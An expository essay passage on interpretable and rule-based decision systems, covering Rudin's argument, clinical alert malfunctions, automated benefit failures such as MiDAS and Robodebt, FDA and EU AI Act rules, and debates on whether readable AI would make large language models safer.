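Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a strong general case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to the common practice of using a black box and then building another model to explain it. She argues that the explanation cannot match the black box perfectly, because if it did, people could use it instead. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user does not know which. A model that people can read directly does not need a separate explanation that might misdescribe it.

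Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She reports that a model with three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves. Rudin suspects many judges don't know this, and says a transparent model would let them see it.

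Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models are less accurate, arguing that this is often untrue for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, blood pressures and past convictions. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. The pneumonia work also supports her, since a readable model matched the best of the others by 2015, though in the 1990s the readable methods had been clearly worse on one of the datasets.

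Rudin's argument depends partly on the decision being important enough to justify the work, since she accepts that machine learning grew up around low-stakes uses such as online advertising. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for data analysts that takes the same position, says people should avoid black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless they are absolutely necessary, and should aim for a readable model that is as accurate as the black box. Matching that accuracy is most plausible when the inputs already mean something to people. For images, where neural networks have a large advantage, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy. She allows that a black box might be necessary somewhere, but says she had not encountered such a case in medicine, criminal justice, energy or finance.

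The model also has to be small enough to understand. Rudin says that people can handle about seven items at once, and she treats having few terms as a useful measure of interpretability for structured data. She does not claim that every rule-based model is interpretable. The three-rule model is easily small enough, but XCON and MYCIN would be too large.

The apartment experiments cast doubt on one step in Rudin's argument, that people who can see what a model leaves out will allow for it. Participants with the clear two-fact model could see that it ignored bedrooms, and had to answer a question about how many facts it used. They still corrected it less than other participants did when the number of bedrooms mattered. Judges might do better because they have more training and more reason to be careful, but Rudin offers no experiment showing that they do. Her case for letting auditors, researchers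 and defendants examine a model before or after its use is stronger, because they have time to look for faults.

### From ten lines to thousands of rules

Lage and colleagues used at most ten rules, not counting the definitions of concepts, and the most complex apartment model had eight weights. Everything the participants needed fitted on one screen. People stop reading the whole model as the number of parts grows. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with over 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They called it intelligible, but they explained its predictions for three patients, using the six most important terms for each, rather than examining the whole model.

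This was sensible because a doctor can check six reasons against what she knows of a patient, and MYCIN's explanations had similarly covered one consultation at a time. But a fault in a term that matters only for a rare kind of patient will stay hidden until such a patient arrives. Because the model adds its terms together, a team could read all 4,000 in about 67 hours, at a minute each, and know what each one contributes, which was not possible with XCON's rules.

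A rough calculation suggests that predicting a system like XCON by hand would be slow and error-prone. An average order in 1980 took 1,056 steps. If a person needed six seconds for each step, about the time an extra concept added for readers in the alien recipe experiment, one order would take about an hour and three quarters. If they got one step in a thousand wrong, and any mistake spoiled the result, they would get only about 35% of orders right. Experienced maintainers would be much quicker at routine steps, but they would also have to find the right rule among hundreds, so the real figures could be better or worse.

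Laboratory participants also differ from the people who maintain large rule bases. They learned the rules in a few minutes, for a small fee, while Digital's trainees spent about a year learning the work. An experienced maintainer knows which parts of a system to ignore and can run it on a test case instead of tracing it by hand. The experiments therefore cannot show that a skilled maintainer would miss an error in a system of thousands of rules. But they give a reason not to assume that someone using a system's advice would catch one, especially hospital staff with many patients and little time to question each alert.

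## Failures of rule-based systems in hospitals and public benefits

Most hospital alerts come from if-then rules much like MYCIN's. A typical rule suggests a thyroid test if a patient has taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year and has not had the test in the last year. Hospitals call such programs clinical decision support. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces them to the 1980s and notes that doctors now commonly encounter them in electronic patient records. Governments use similar rules to decide who receives benefits. Unlike MYCIN, these systems are in daily use, and hospitals, courts and official inquiries have recorded some of their failures.

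Faults in these systems differ in whether reading the rules could have caught them:

- **Bad rule:** the program does what its authors meant, but what they meant was wrong.
- **Good rule, wrongly coded:** the authors had the right idea, but the program does something else.
- **Wrong data:** the rule is right, but the facts it receives are not.
- **Unread rule:** somebody with the power to object would have done so, but never saw the rule.

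One failure can involve several of these.

### Four alerts at a Boston hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital. (Adam Wright is not the Wright who described AT&T's PROSE.) They had access to the source code, records of when each alert appeared, and the people who built the system. They estimated the number of missing or extra alerts by working out how many would normally have appeared during each failure, allowing for weekends and gradual growth.

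| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
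| Reminders of all kinds | A software upgrade changed the code that processed the rules | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease | A separate service that classified drugs stopped recognising any drug of this type | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

These are counts of alerts, not patients, because the same alert can appear many times for one person.

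The amiodarone failure was very hard to notice. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but they would not have needed an alert for a year anyway. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly. Wright discovered the problem by chance while showing the system to other researchers on test patients, and the hospital fixed it the next day. Nobody had changed the rule, and a doctor who checked it against a textbook would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was a mismatch between the drug code in the rule and the one in the hospital's list of drugs.

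The lead rule is the opposite case, since anyone who opened it would have wondered why it checked whether a two-year-old smoked. Even so, a reader could not have worked out the effect from the rule alone. Whoever added the conditions for sex and smoking status left their values blank, and the software treated a blank condition as false. The alert could therefore never appear, even though Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. For more than two years, nobody who would have objected to the rule read it.

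It was also hard to find out what had happened. The hospital's knowledge engineers were supposed to record every change by hand, but their record showed no change to the lead rule since 2006. The software's automatic log was faulty too, so Wright's team had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had looked like. The team suspects that an engineer opened the wrong rule. Someone later removed the conditions, also without recording it.

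In the other two failures, the rules were sound. The upgrade included a code cleanup meant to make maintenance easier. As a result, the program advised the doctor of a healthy two-month-old boy to order mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test. The aspirin rule referred to a class of drugs instead of listing each one. Referring to the class would have protected it from the kind of change that disabled the amiodarone alert, but it also made the rule depend on the classification service. That service failed after someone restarted its server, and the rule then received data wrongly showing that no patient was taking aspirin.

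Users complained about the extra alerts almost at once, but for more than a year no one noticed the two sets of missing alerts. After the amiodarone case, the team plotted the daily count for each of the 201 active alerts, and the lead alert immediately stood out. Jan Aikins had found faulty MYCIN rules similarly, by counting how often each one succeeded.

### How common such failures are

Wright's team also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software, through their professional association's mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had at least one a year. Eighteen blamed upgrades of the records software, and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields. Twelve mentioned rules that someone had switched on or off by mistake. Twenty-four had learned of faults from users, 14 from using the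 system themselves, and only nine from routine testing. None was totally confident that the hospital could catch every fault before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

The respondents were volunteers, and people who have seen a failure are more likely to answer, so the survey may overstate how common failures are. It may also miss some, because respondents could report only the faults they knew about. The survey is good evidence that such failures happen at more than one hospital, but a poor measure of how often they occur.

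In a larger study, Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 cases from 14 American sites, using interviews, an online form and records of alerts. Grouped by where the fault lay, their cases look like this:

| Where the fault lay | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The design of the rule | 11 | A specialist who meant to include every form of the drug heparin listed only one |
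| The coding of the rule | 14 | An analyst entered the wrong minimum age for a chlamydia test, such as 10 instead of 16 |
| Something the rule relied on, such as drug codes, units, the records software or an outside service | 37 | A new brand of an epilepsy drug went on sale, and the rule's list did not include it |
| Other | 6 | In two separate years nobody switched on the flu vaccine reminder, because the person responsible was on leave |

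A doctor who read the rules carefully might have caught many of the 25 faults in design and coding. Reading the rules would seldom have been enough to catch the 37 in the third row, because the doctor would also have needed to know what the pharmacy, the laboratory or the software company had changed. Digital's maintainers had a similar burden with XCON.

Of the 68 faults, 33 made alerts appear when they should not have, and 18 kept alerts from appearing when they should have. Faults of the second kind are probably undercounted, because users reported 37 of the 68 and mostly notice unwanted alerts. Testing found only five, but this understates how many faults testing catches, because the study left out most of those that hospitals had caught before a rule went live. Too few reports included harm to patients for the cases to be classified by it, as the study had originally planned.

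Later studies report similar faults, along with some that originate outside the software. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving how a patient takes a drug. For example, an alert meant for a drug that circulates through the whole body may appear for a nasal spray. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* gives examples of alerts based on outdated or incorrect data. Staff often enter vital signs some time after measuring them, so an alert may respond to a situation that has passed, and an allergy recorded by mistake produces false warnings.

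Some rules are bad even when they work as designed. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* mentions a reminder about cholesterol screening for a patient in a hospice and one about weight loss during an attempt to restart a patient's heart. A doctor who read "offer cholesterol screening to men over 35 who have not had it" would probably approve it without thinking of dying patients, just as a reader of MYCIN's advice on cholera might not think of dehydration. The paper reports that doctors accept most alerts less than 10% of the time, and after many useless alerts they may also ignore an important one.

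The most recent large review, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025), covered about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted Mayo Clinic staff between January and June 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all dismissals. Staff took no action on 99% of the roughly 300,000 warnings that nobody had verified a patient's home medicines. One cause was that doctors sometimes opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it.

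Another of the eleven alerts warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection. It began appearing much more often in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error in the rule's logic and no recent change to it. The hospital's practice had changed, and a reader comparing the rule with its specification would have found that they still agreed. The Mayo team defines a malfunction broadly, as any undesired output. A high rate of dismissal does not prove that a rule is faulty, since a nurse may dismiss a correct reminder because she has already done the task, and regulators required some of the most dismissed alerts.

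### Home care in Arkansas

Hospital alerts advise a professional who can ignore them, but in public benefits a rule may decide the outcome, and the person affected may never see the rule.

Arkansas pays carers to help elderly and disabled people at home through Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used her judgement to set their hours of care. The state then adopted a computer program that used about 60 answers from a long questionnaire to place each person in one of 23 groups, and gave everyone in a group the same hours. Colin Lecher's 2018 article in The Verge, *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. When people asked for a reason, the assessors could only say that the computer had made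 the decision.

The faults came out when Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, took the state to court. Lecher reports that the company supplying the software had used a version that ignored diabetes problems. The company had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave the wrong result for hundreds of people and reduced hours for most of them. Both rules were sound but wrongly coded, at least in the view of the researchers who designed the method. Some of the data was also wrong. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because he had no foot.

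The program covered several thousand people, some of whom gained hours of care under the new method. In May 2018, in *Ledgerwood v. Arkansas Department of Human Services*, a state judge struck the method down because the department had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. Notice lets people read a proposed rule and object to it. Reading the method might not have exposed the coding errors, since the software differed from the published method, but home-care users could have pointed out what the questionnaire missed.

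### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims. For almost two years, it could determine that someone had committed fraud without any human review. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread the total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, according to a federal appeals court's decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). If someone earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job, and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight, MiDAS would calculate earnings of $500 for every week and flag eight weeks of undeclared income.

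The program then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. One question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information. If the person did not answer within ten days, the system treated the silence as fraud. The person had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount and interest.

Both parts of this rule were bad. Spreading the wages creates false suspicion whenever someone's earnings are uneven, as they usually are for people who have just lost a job, and a person may fail to reply for many innocent reasons. Mistakes in employers' reports could add to the errors. The logic is so simple that a claims officer could have predicted these results within a few minutes of reading it.

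Claimants, their lawyers and local reporters exposed the problem, and a federal lawsuit followed in 2015. The agency stopped the fully automatic decisions that summer. When the state reviewed 22,427 of them, it found that about 93% were wrong. By later estimates, around 40,000 people were falsely accused. Human involvement helped but did not solve the problem. The state also reversed about 44% of the fraud findings in which staff had taken some part. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*.

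### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the annual income that people had declared to the tax office with the income they had reported every fortnight while receiving benefits. If the two did not match and the person could not supply old payslips, the program divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

For example, a benefit might fall by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above A$150 a fortnight. A woman earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights in which she claims the benefit. The program uses her average income over the year, A$650 a fortnight, which is A$500 above the threshold. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$250 a fortnight and generates a bill for A$3,250, although she owes nothing.

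In November 2019, the Australian government gave up defending income averaging in a test case. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

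Robodebt failed even though several people had read its rule and objected. According to the Royal Commission, lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to ministers said that no new law was necessary and did not explain the averaging. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the point, and the scheme continued for more than two years. Because the rule was readable, experts could say exactly what was wrong with it, but they had no power to stop it, and the ministers who had that power did not see the objection.

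A smaller Australian case resembles the amiodarone alert. An automated system cancelled the benefits of jobseekers who repeatedly failed to meet their obligations. In April 2022 the law changed to give officials a choice about whether to cancel, so they had to consider each person's circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government, reported in August 2025 that the system had kept cancelling benefits automatically until July 2024, affecting 964 people. The rule had matched the old law, but nobody updated it. A person reading the rule in 2023 could have found the fault only by also reading the new law.

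### What incident reports cannot count

These cases cannot show that rule-based systems fail more often than other systems. The reports don't give the total number of rules or decisions, and nobody knows how many other hospital alerts or benefit rules were working properly. Michigan's 93% is a true error rate, but for a single system that became famous because it was so bad. A comparison would also need equally thorough reports on the alternatives. In Arkansas, for example, nurses used to set people's hours by judgement, and nobody seems to have measured how consistent they were.

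Failures of explicit rules may also be easier to discover and prove, which would make readable systems overrepresented in the records. A lawyer can show a court that dividing a year's income by 26 gives the wrong answer, while a caseworker's bias or an error in a neural network leaves much less evidence. The cases do show that a single rule can repeat the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times over several years.

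### American medical software and independent review

American law relies on readability, or something close to it, when it decides which medical software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support from that category in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current explanation of the exclusion. It is guidance and does not bind anyone, but companies generally follow it. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four conditions:

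1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with material such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain in plain language its purpose, the information it needs, how its method works and how well it performed in clinical studies. It should also show how the logic applies to the patient in question and report any missing data. The agency warns against information overload, so it does not want doctors to receive every rule. The guidance also allows methods that are not based on rules, such as machine learning, if the software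 supplies enough background.

One of the guidance's examples is almost exactly MYCIN's task. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that suggests a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, if it meets the other conditions. The agency would still regulate the same software if it also diagnosed the infection from laboratory spectroscopy. Most of the Boston alerts would probably fall outside device regulation too, because the guidance lists preventive care reminders as software that can fall outside it.

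There is a good case for this arrangement. A doctor who can see that a reminder comes from a published guideline, and can check it against the patient in front of her, can more easily reject bad advice. Hospitals also change their alerts constantly, and a federal review of each change would slow down corrections. FDA also takes the limits of human attention seriously. Its guidance discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Under that guidance, software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because a doctor would have no time to review the reasons.

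The condition is weak because it covers only recommendations that a doctor sees. When the amiodarone alert failed, there was no recommendation to review. FDA's account of automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt appeared, but the condition does not help with that error. In other cases the stated basis was sound and the fault was in a code or an outside service. The experiments on apartment prices also cast some doubt on whether seeing the basis is enough, although their participants were not doctors. Because these alerts are not devices, the rules that require reports of dangerous device malfunctions do not apply to them, which is one reason their failures are so hard to count.

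Lawyers have raised narrower objections. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth but still has not said which decisions count as urgent. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

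### Rules written by people under the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer, from the input it receives, how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This exclusion depends on who wrote the rules, not on whether anyone can read them, so a one-line formula and a set of 6,200 rules that no single person understands could both be excluded.

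An expert system may still count as an AI system. The same recital lists "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques that allow inference. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition give early medical expert systems as an example, because they draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists supplied. The guidelines are not binding. On this reading, MYCIN would be an AI system, but Robodebt's averaging almost certainly would not.

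The argument for the exclusion is that the Act would otherwise cover ordinary software, such as payroll programs and spreadsheets, whose authors can already explain what each step does and be held responsible for it. Other laws still apply to such software. EU data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions about people made solely by automated means, whether or not the program counts as AI. Courts can also strike down unlawful rules, as they did in Arkansas and Australia.

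But those courts acted only after years of harm, while the AI Act's duties are meant to apply beforehand. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties would apply if a European government trained a model to estimate how much its citizens had been overpaid. They probably would not apply if the government instead based its estimates on annual income divided by 26, although its demands for money could be just as wrong.

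## Whether the lessons apply to large AI models

The builders of a large language model write a training procedure rather than the model's rules. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Critics call the result "giant inscrutable matrices" (a matrix is a table of numbers), and some of them hope a more readable kind of AI would be safer. Belle and Marcus, for example, argue that combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning is the most promising path to robust AI, particularly where people need explanations. In April 2025 a member of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, asked *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* and guessed that such systems either could not compete or would mean starting from scratch.

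Opponents of this hope often point to expert systems and Cyc, and say that people have already tried readable AI and it failed. Both sides rely mostly on reasoning rather than experiments, much of it in forum posts. But several of their premises concern systems like MYCIN and XCON, so we can check them against the historical record.

### What the names contribute

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, denies that logical or causal models are easier to understand than neural networks. His example is a small causal diagram. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of them can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Anyone can follow it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

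1. The model would calculate exactly the same things if random strings replaced the names "season", "rain" and "sprinkler".
2. To interpret a model is to find out what its parts correspond to in the world.
3. Without the names, this is as hard for a part of a causal diagram as for a part of a neural network.
4. So the causal diagram is no easier to interpret, and the names only make people feel that it is.

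Drew McDermott had made the same point with his label "G0034". Wentworth adds that labeling a part "tree" doesn't help anyone check that it tracks trees. He thinks we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because their lack of labels at least makes our ignorance obvious.

Replacing the names in a hand-made diagram with random strings leaves the calculation unchanged, but it throws away information that the builders had. A name usually records where a value comes from. The season comes from a calendar, and the sprinkler's state might come from a sensor on its valve. In MYCIN, the word "alcoholic" appeared in a question to a doctor, who answered it in the ordinary sense. Nobody had this kind of information for a neural network to begin with, so researchers have to work out which parts to look at before they can ask what the parts mean.

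A hand-made model also comes with a known procedure for combining its parts. If researchers discovered that a neural network was doing the calculations of a belief network, they would count it as great progress, even if they couldn't yet say what each part stood for. With an actual belief network, they know the calculations from the start. So hand-labelled parts leave less to decipher, though a reader still has to check that the labels are right.

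Names are not essential, however. In an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on reverse-engineering neural networks, Chris Olah observes that a variable in a program gets its meaning from how the program's operations use it. People have often managed to understand very large programs from machine code alone, without any names. This was slow work, and Olah expects neural networks to be at least as difficult.

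Size matters more than either point. A comment under Wentworth's post describes a hypothetical problem that takes 5 parameters in a probabilistic model and 5,000 in a neural network, where the probabilistic model is plainly easier to read. At a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, the probabilistic model may still be easier to read in some technical sense, but nobody can read either model.

People also could not label a model of that size by hand. Cyc's staff entered about 15,000 assertions per person-year, and at that rate a trillion parts would take about 67 million person-years. A learning program would have to create the parts, and they would not have names. A language model could suggest names, but somebody would have to check them. Wentworth's argument therefore seems wrong about systems the size of MYCIN and probably right about a causal model as broad as a language model.

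### Whether the world is to blame

A pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, argues that switching away from neural networks would not help. The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, and to others who have implied that we should look for a paradigm that is easier to interpret. It has three premises:

- Every generally intelligent system we know of, including the brains of very different animals, consists of a great many simple connected units. Decades of attempts to do without them have failed.
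- Among systems of this sort, today's neural networks are the easiest to study. Researchers can copy their weights exactly and run them step by step, which they can't do with a living brain.
- A model that predicts all kinds of human writing must represent most of what people write about, so it will be hard to understand whatever its form.

1a3orn concludes that a much more readable alternative to neural networks probably doesn't exist and that talk of one distracts people, but admits that the failure of other approaches doesn't prove this. 1a3orn is also fairly hopeful about understanding present networks. Researchers have worked out how some small networks solve their tasks, and they have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But at the time, nobody had explained the vast majority of the weights in a model like GPT-4.

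The record of smaller systems supports only part of the premise about the world's complexity. XCON grew as Digital's products multiplied. But AT&T's products changed almost as fast, and PROSE kept each product's limits in one place where a maintainer could find them. Caruana's pneumonia model had 56 readable terms and was as accurate as methods that nobody could read. In both cases, the models being compared covered the same domain, or nearly so, and the form of the model made a large difference to its readers. But 1a3orn is talking about all of human writing, and no one has built a readable model with that range. The post's prediction is untested, and these examples are too small to refute it.

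*Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (Byrnes, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by asking where an AI would keep an ordinary fact, such as that tires are usually black. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sees two possibilities. If programmers write such facts into the source code, it will become too long for anyone to follow, because some tires are not black and black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. He cites Liu's essay on Cyc here. If programmers don't write the facts, they must write a learning algorithm that discovers them. That algorithm may be short and clear, but the one that produced GPT-3 was too, and Yudkowsky called GPT-3 inscrutable.

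Byrnes also doubts that a smaller model would be enough. He considers one with 175,000 parameters, a millionth as many as GPT-3, and points out that an average adult knows 20,000 words. That leaves fewer than nine parameters to store each word and everything the person knows about it.

A third possibility is that a program could learn its facts and store them in a format that people had designed. Anyone could then look up the entry for tires, even though nobody had written it. Before deep learning succeeded, one could have hoped for a learning algorithm that produced a billion concepts in a known format. Byrnes would answer that a billion unlabelled concepts with numbered links between them are no more help than a matrix. His argument therefore depends on the labels, as Wentworth's does.

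### Would a full explanation be an expert system?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, uses the failure of expert systems as a premise in a proof by contradiction. Quan Cheng, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
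3. A set of human-readable rules is functionally equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than large language models.
5. So the rules could not cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly those that rules cannot capture, and that expert systems had already achieved the explainable ones 40 years ago.

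The proof fails because it uses "expert system" in two senses. When Cheng equates readable rules with an expert system, the term has to cover any set of rules, of any size and origin. The historical claim is about programs that people built, mostly by interviewing specialists, and the largest of those I have described had several thousand rules. We can infer little from their weaknesses about a much larger set of rules obtained in another way.

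A complete set of rules already exists for any language model, because a computer runs the model by following exact instructions. A typical one amounts to "multiply this number by 0.034 and add the result to that one". A person can read each instruction, and together the instructions reproduce everything the model does, but there are far too many for anyone to read them all. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 243,000 years.

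Cheng would presumably reply that nobody could call such a list human-readable. That is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because "human-readable" now means that a person can take in the rules as a whole, and by that standard XCON was not readable either. The conclusion then depends on a new premise, that no set of rules small enough for a person to grasp could match a language model. This is probably true, but the history of expert systems doesn't show it, because their builders were trying to write down what specialists said, and nobody tried to compress a language model into rules.

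Two other steps in the argument are doubtful. Cheng counts only rules as explanations, yet doctors could read and correct the curves in Caruana's pneumonia model, which is not an expert system. And even if rules can't capture some of a model's abilities, they may still capture some valuable ones. For example, a language model's ability to add two numbers is valuable, and there is no obvious reason researchers could not find a readable account of how it does so.

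The history does support a narrower claim that Cheng also makes, that experts cannot put much of what they know into words. Feigenbaum said so in 1977, and Forsythe's fieldwork suggests the same. This is good evidence against building a rule base by interviewing experts. It is much less relevant to rules that a program learns from data, or to systems that keep only some of their knowledge in rules.

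Cheng thinks research on interpreting neural networks can still reduce the most dangerous blind spots. He advises limiting what a model can do, for example through its permissions, instead of trusting that training has given it good intentions. That advice is sensible even if the proof is wrong.

### Building a system so that people can prove things about it

Another defence of the hope doesn't require anyone to read the whole system. Engineers who need a secure program usually restrict how programmers write it, rather than accepting any program that works and trying to secure it afterwards. Several replies to Byrnes took up this comparison with software, and it is a good one.

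A small example shows why the method of construction matters. Suppose a program has to stop eventually. If it counts down from a whole number to zero, anyone can see that it will. Now consider a program with two rules, which it repeats until it reaches 1:

- If the number is even, halve it.
- If the number is odd, triple it and add 1.

Starting from 7, the program goes up to 22, down to 11, up to 34, and reaches 1 after 16 steps. People have checked every starting number up to 2^71, and the program always stops. Mathematicians have tried for decades to prove that it stops for all numbers, a claim known as the Collatz conjecture, but nobody has succeeded. These two rules are as readable as any in MYCIN, yet nobody can predict in general what they will do. Programmers who must guarantee that a program stops therefore avoid loops like this one.

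On this view, neural networks are trained without such restrictions, so proving something about a finished network is like proving that a program downloaded without its source code has no security holes. The if-then rules of expert systems were easy to read, but most rule languages did little to limit how one rule could affect another. Digital added restrictions to XCON late, with RIME. PEIRS, which pathologists maintained, had them from the beginning and has one of the better maintenance records. So XCON's difficulties are weak evidence against systems designed from the start so that people can prove things about them.

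People can prove that a program meets a requirement only if they can state the requirement exactly. They can do this for "the program stops" or "the program never recommends tetracycline for a child under eight", but not for "the advice does not harm the patient". The broader a system's work, the more its safety depends on requirements like the last one. Having the source code also doesn't guarantee security, since programmers regularly miss flaws in large programs that they wrote themselves.

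No one has shown that a restricted method can produce a system as capable as a language model. Restricted methods do have a benefit for small learned models, though. An engineer who approximates a physical system with a linear model can guarantee that the model's output will rise steadily with an input, even in a range with no data. Guaranteeing this for a complicated neural network takes considerable effort.

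### A readable learner with unreadable knowledge

A more modest hope is that people could understand how an AI learns and what it is trying to do, even if they can't follow everything it has learned. Early research on what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI had this aim. A small team would work out how a program could improve itself and prove mathematically that its goals would stay the same. Nobody would then need to understand the later versions in detail.

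This plan loosely resembles MYCIN's division between a short inference engine and a long rule base. The plan also avoids Byrnes's dilemma, because it allows the facts about tires to be unreadable.

*Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) considers how much safety such a design would provide. Cole Wyeth thinks that people could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. One of his reasons is a theorem that Shane Legg published in 2006. Roughly, a program that can learn to predict all sequences up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. Another is that knowledge in its most compressed form has no remaining patterns, so it looks random to an outsider.

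Wyeth also doubts that a short algorithm makes a program's goals clear. A language model is trained to give high probability to the word that actually comes next, a precise aim that can be written as a one-line formula. But we can't tell from the formula what the finished model will pursue in use, and Wyeth suspects that the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have the same problem.

Legg's theorem implies that a very capable predictor must be large, but not that it must be disorganised, so it supports pessimism about readable AI less than it may appear to. Wikipedia is far too big for anyone to hold in mind, yet people use it easily because they can find the page they want. A learned model organised in a similar way would be consistent with the theorem and still be readable where it mattered. It is not yet known whether a training method can produce such a model, and Wyeth presents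 his essay as intuitive speculation.

A harder problem is that goals depend on facts. A program whose goal is to keep patients healthy needs a concept of health, and if the program learned that concept, people have to find it in what the program has learned and check it. Even with a perfect goal, a program could harm patients if it had false beliefs about what cures them. MYCIN's certainty factors had already mixed goals and facts in a small way.

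Commenters on Wyeth's essay distinguish between transparent structure and transparent behaviour. Understanding a system's design may let a reader rule out particular failures. For example, a program that ignores very small probabilities cannot be swayed by a stranger's promise of an enormous reward at tiny odds. But the system may still fail in other ways. One commenter says of understanding a system well, "Often it just means you know how the AI will kill you." Understanding a system can therefore make its failures predictable without making it reliable.

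Wyeth still expects a deeper theory of intelligence to lead to somewhat more elegant algorithms. He hopes they would also be much safer, because people could choose the algorithms' goals more wisely. On his account, shorter code would contribute little to that safety.

### Learned models fail too

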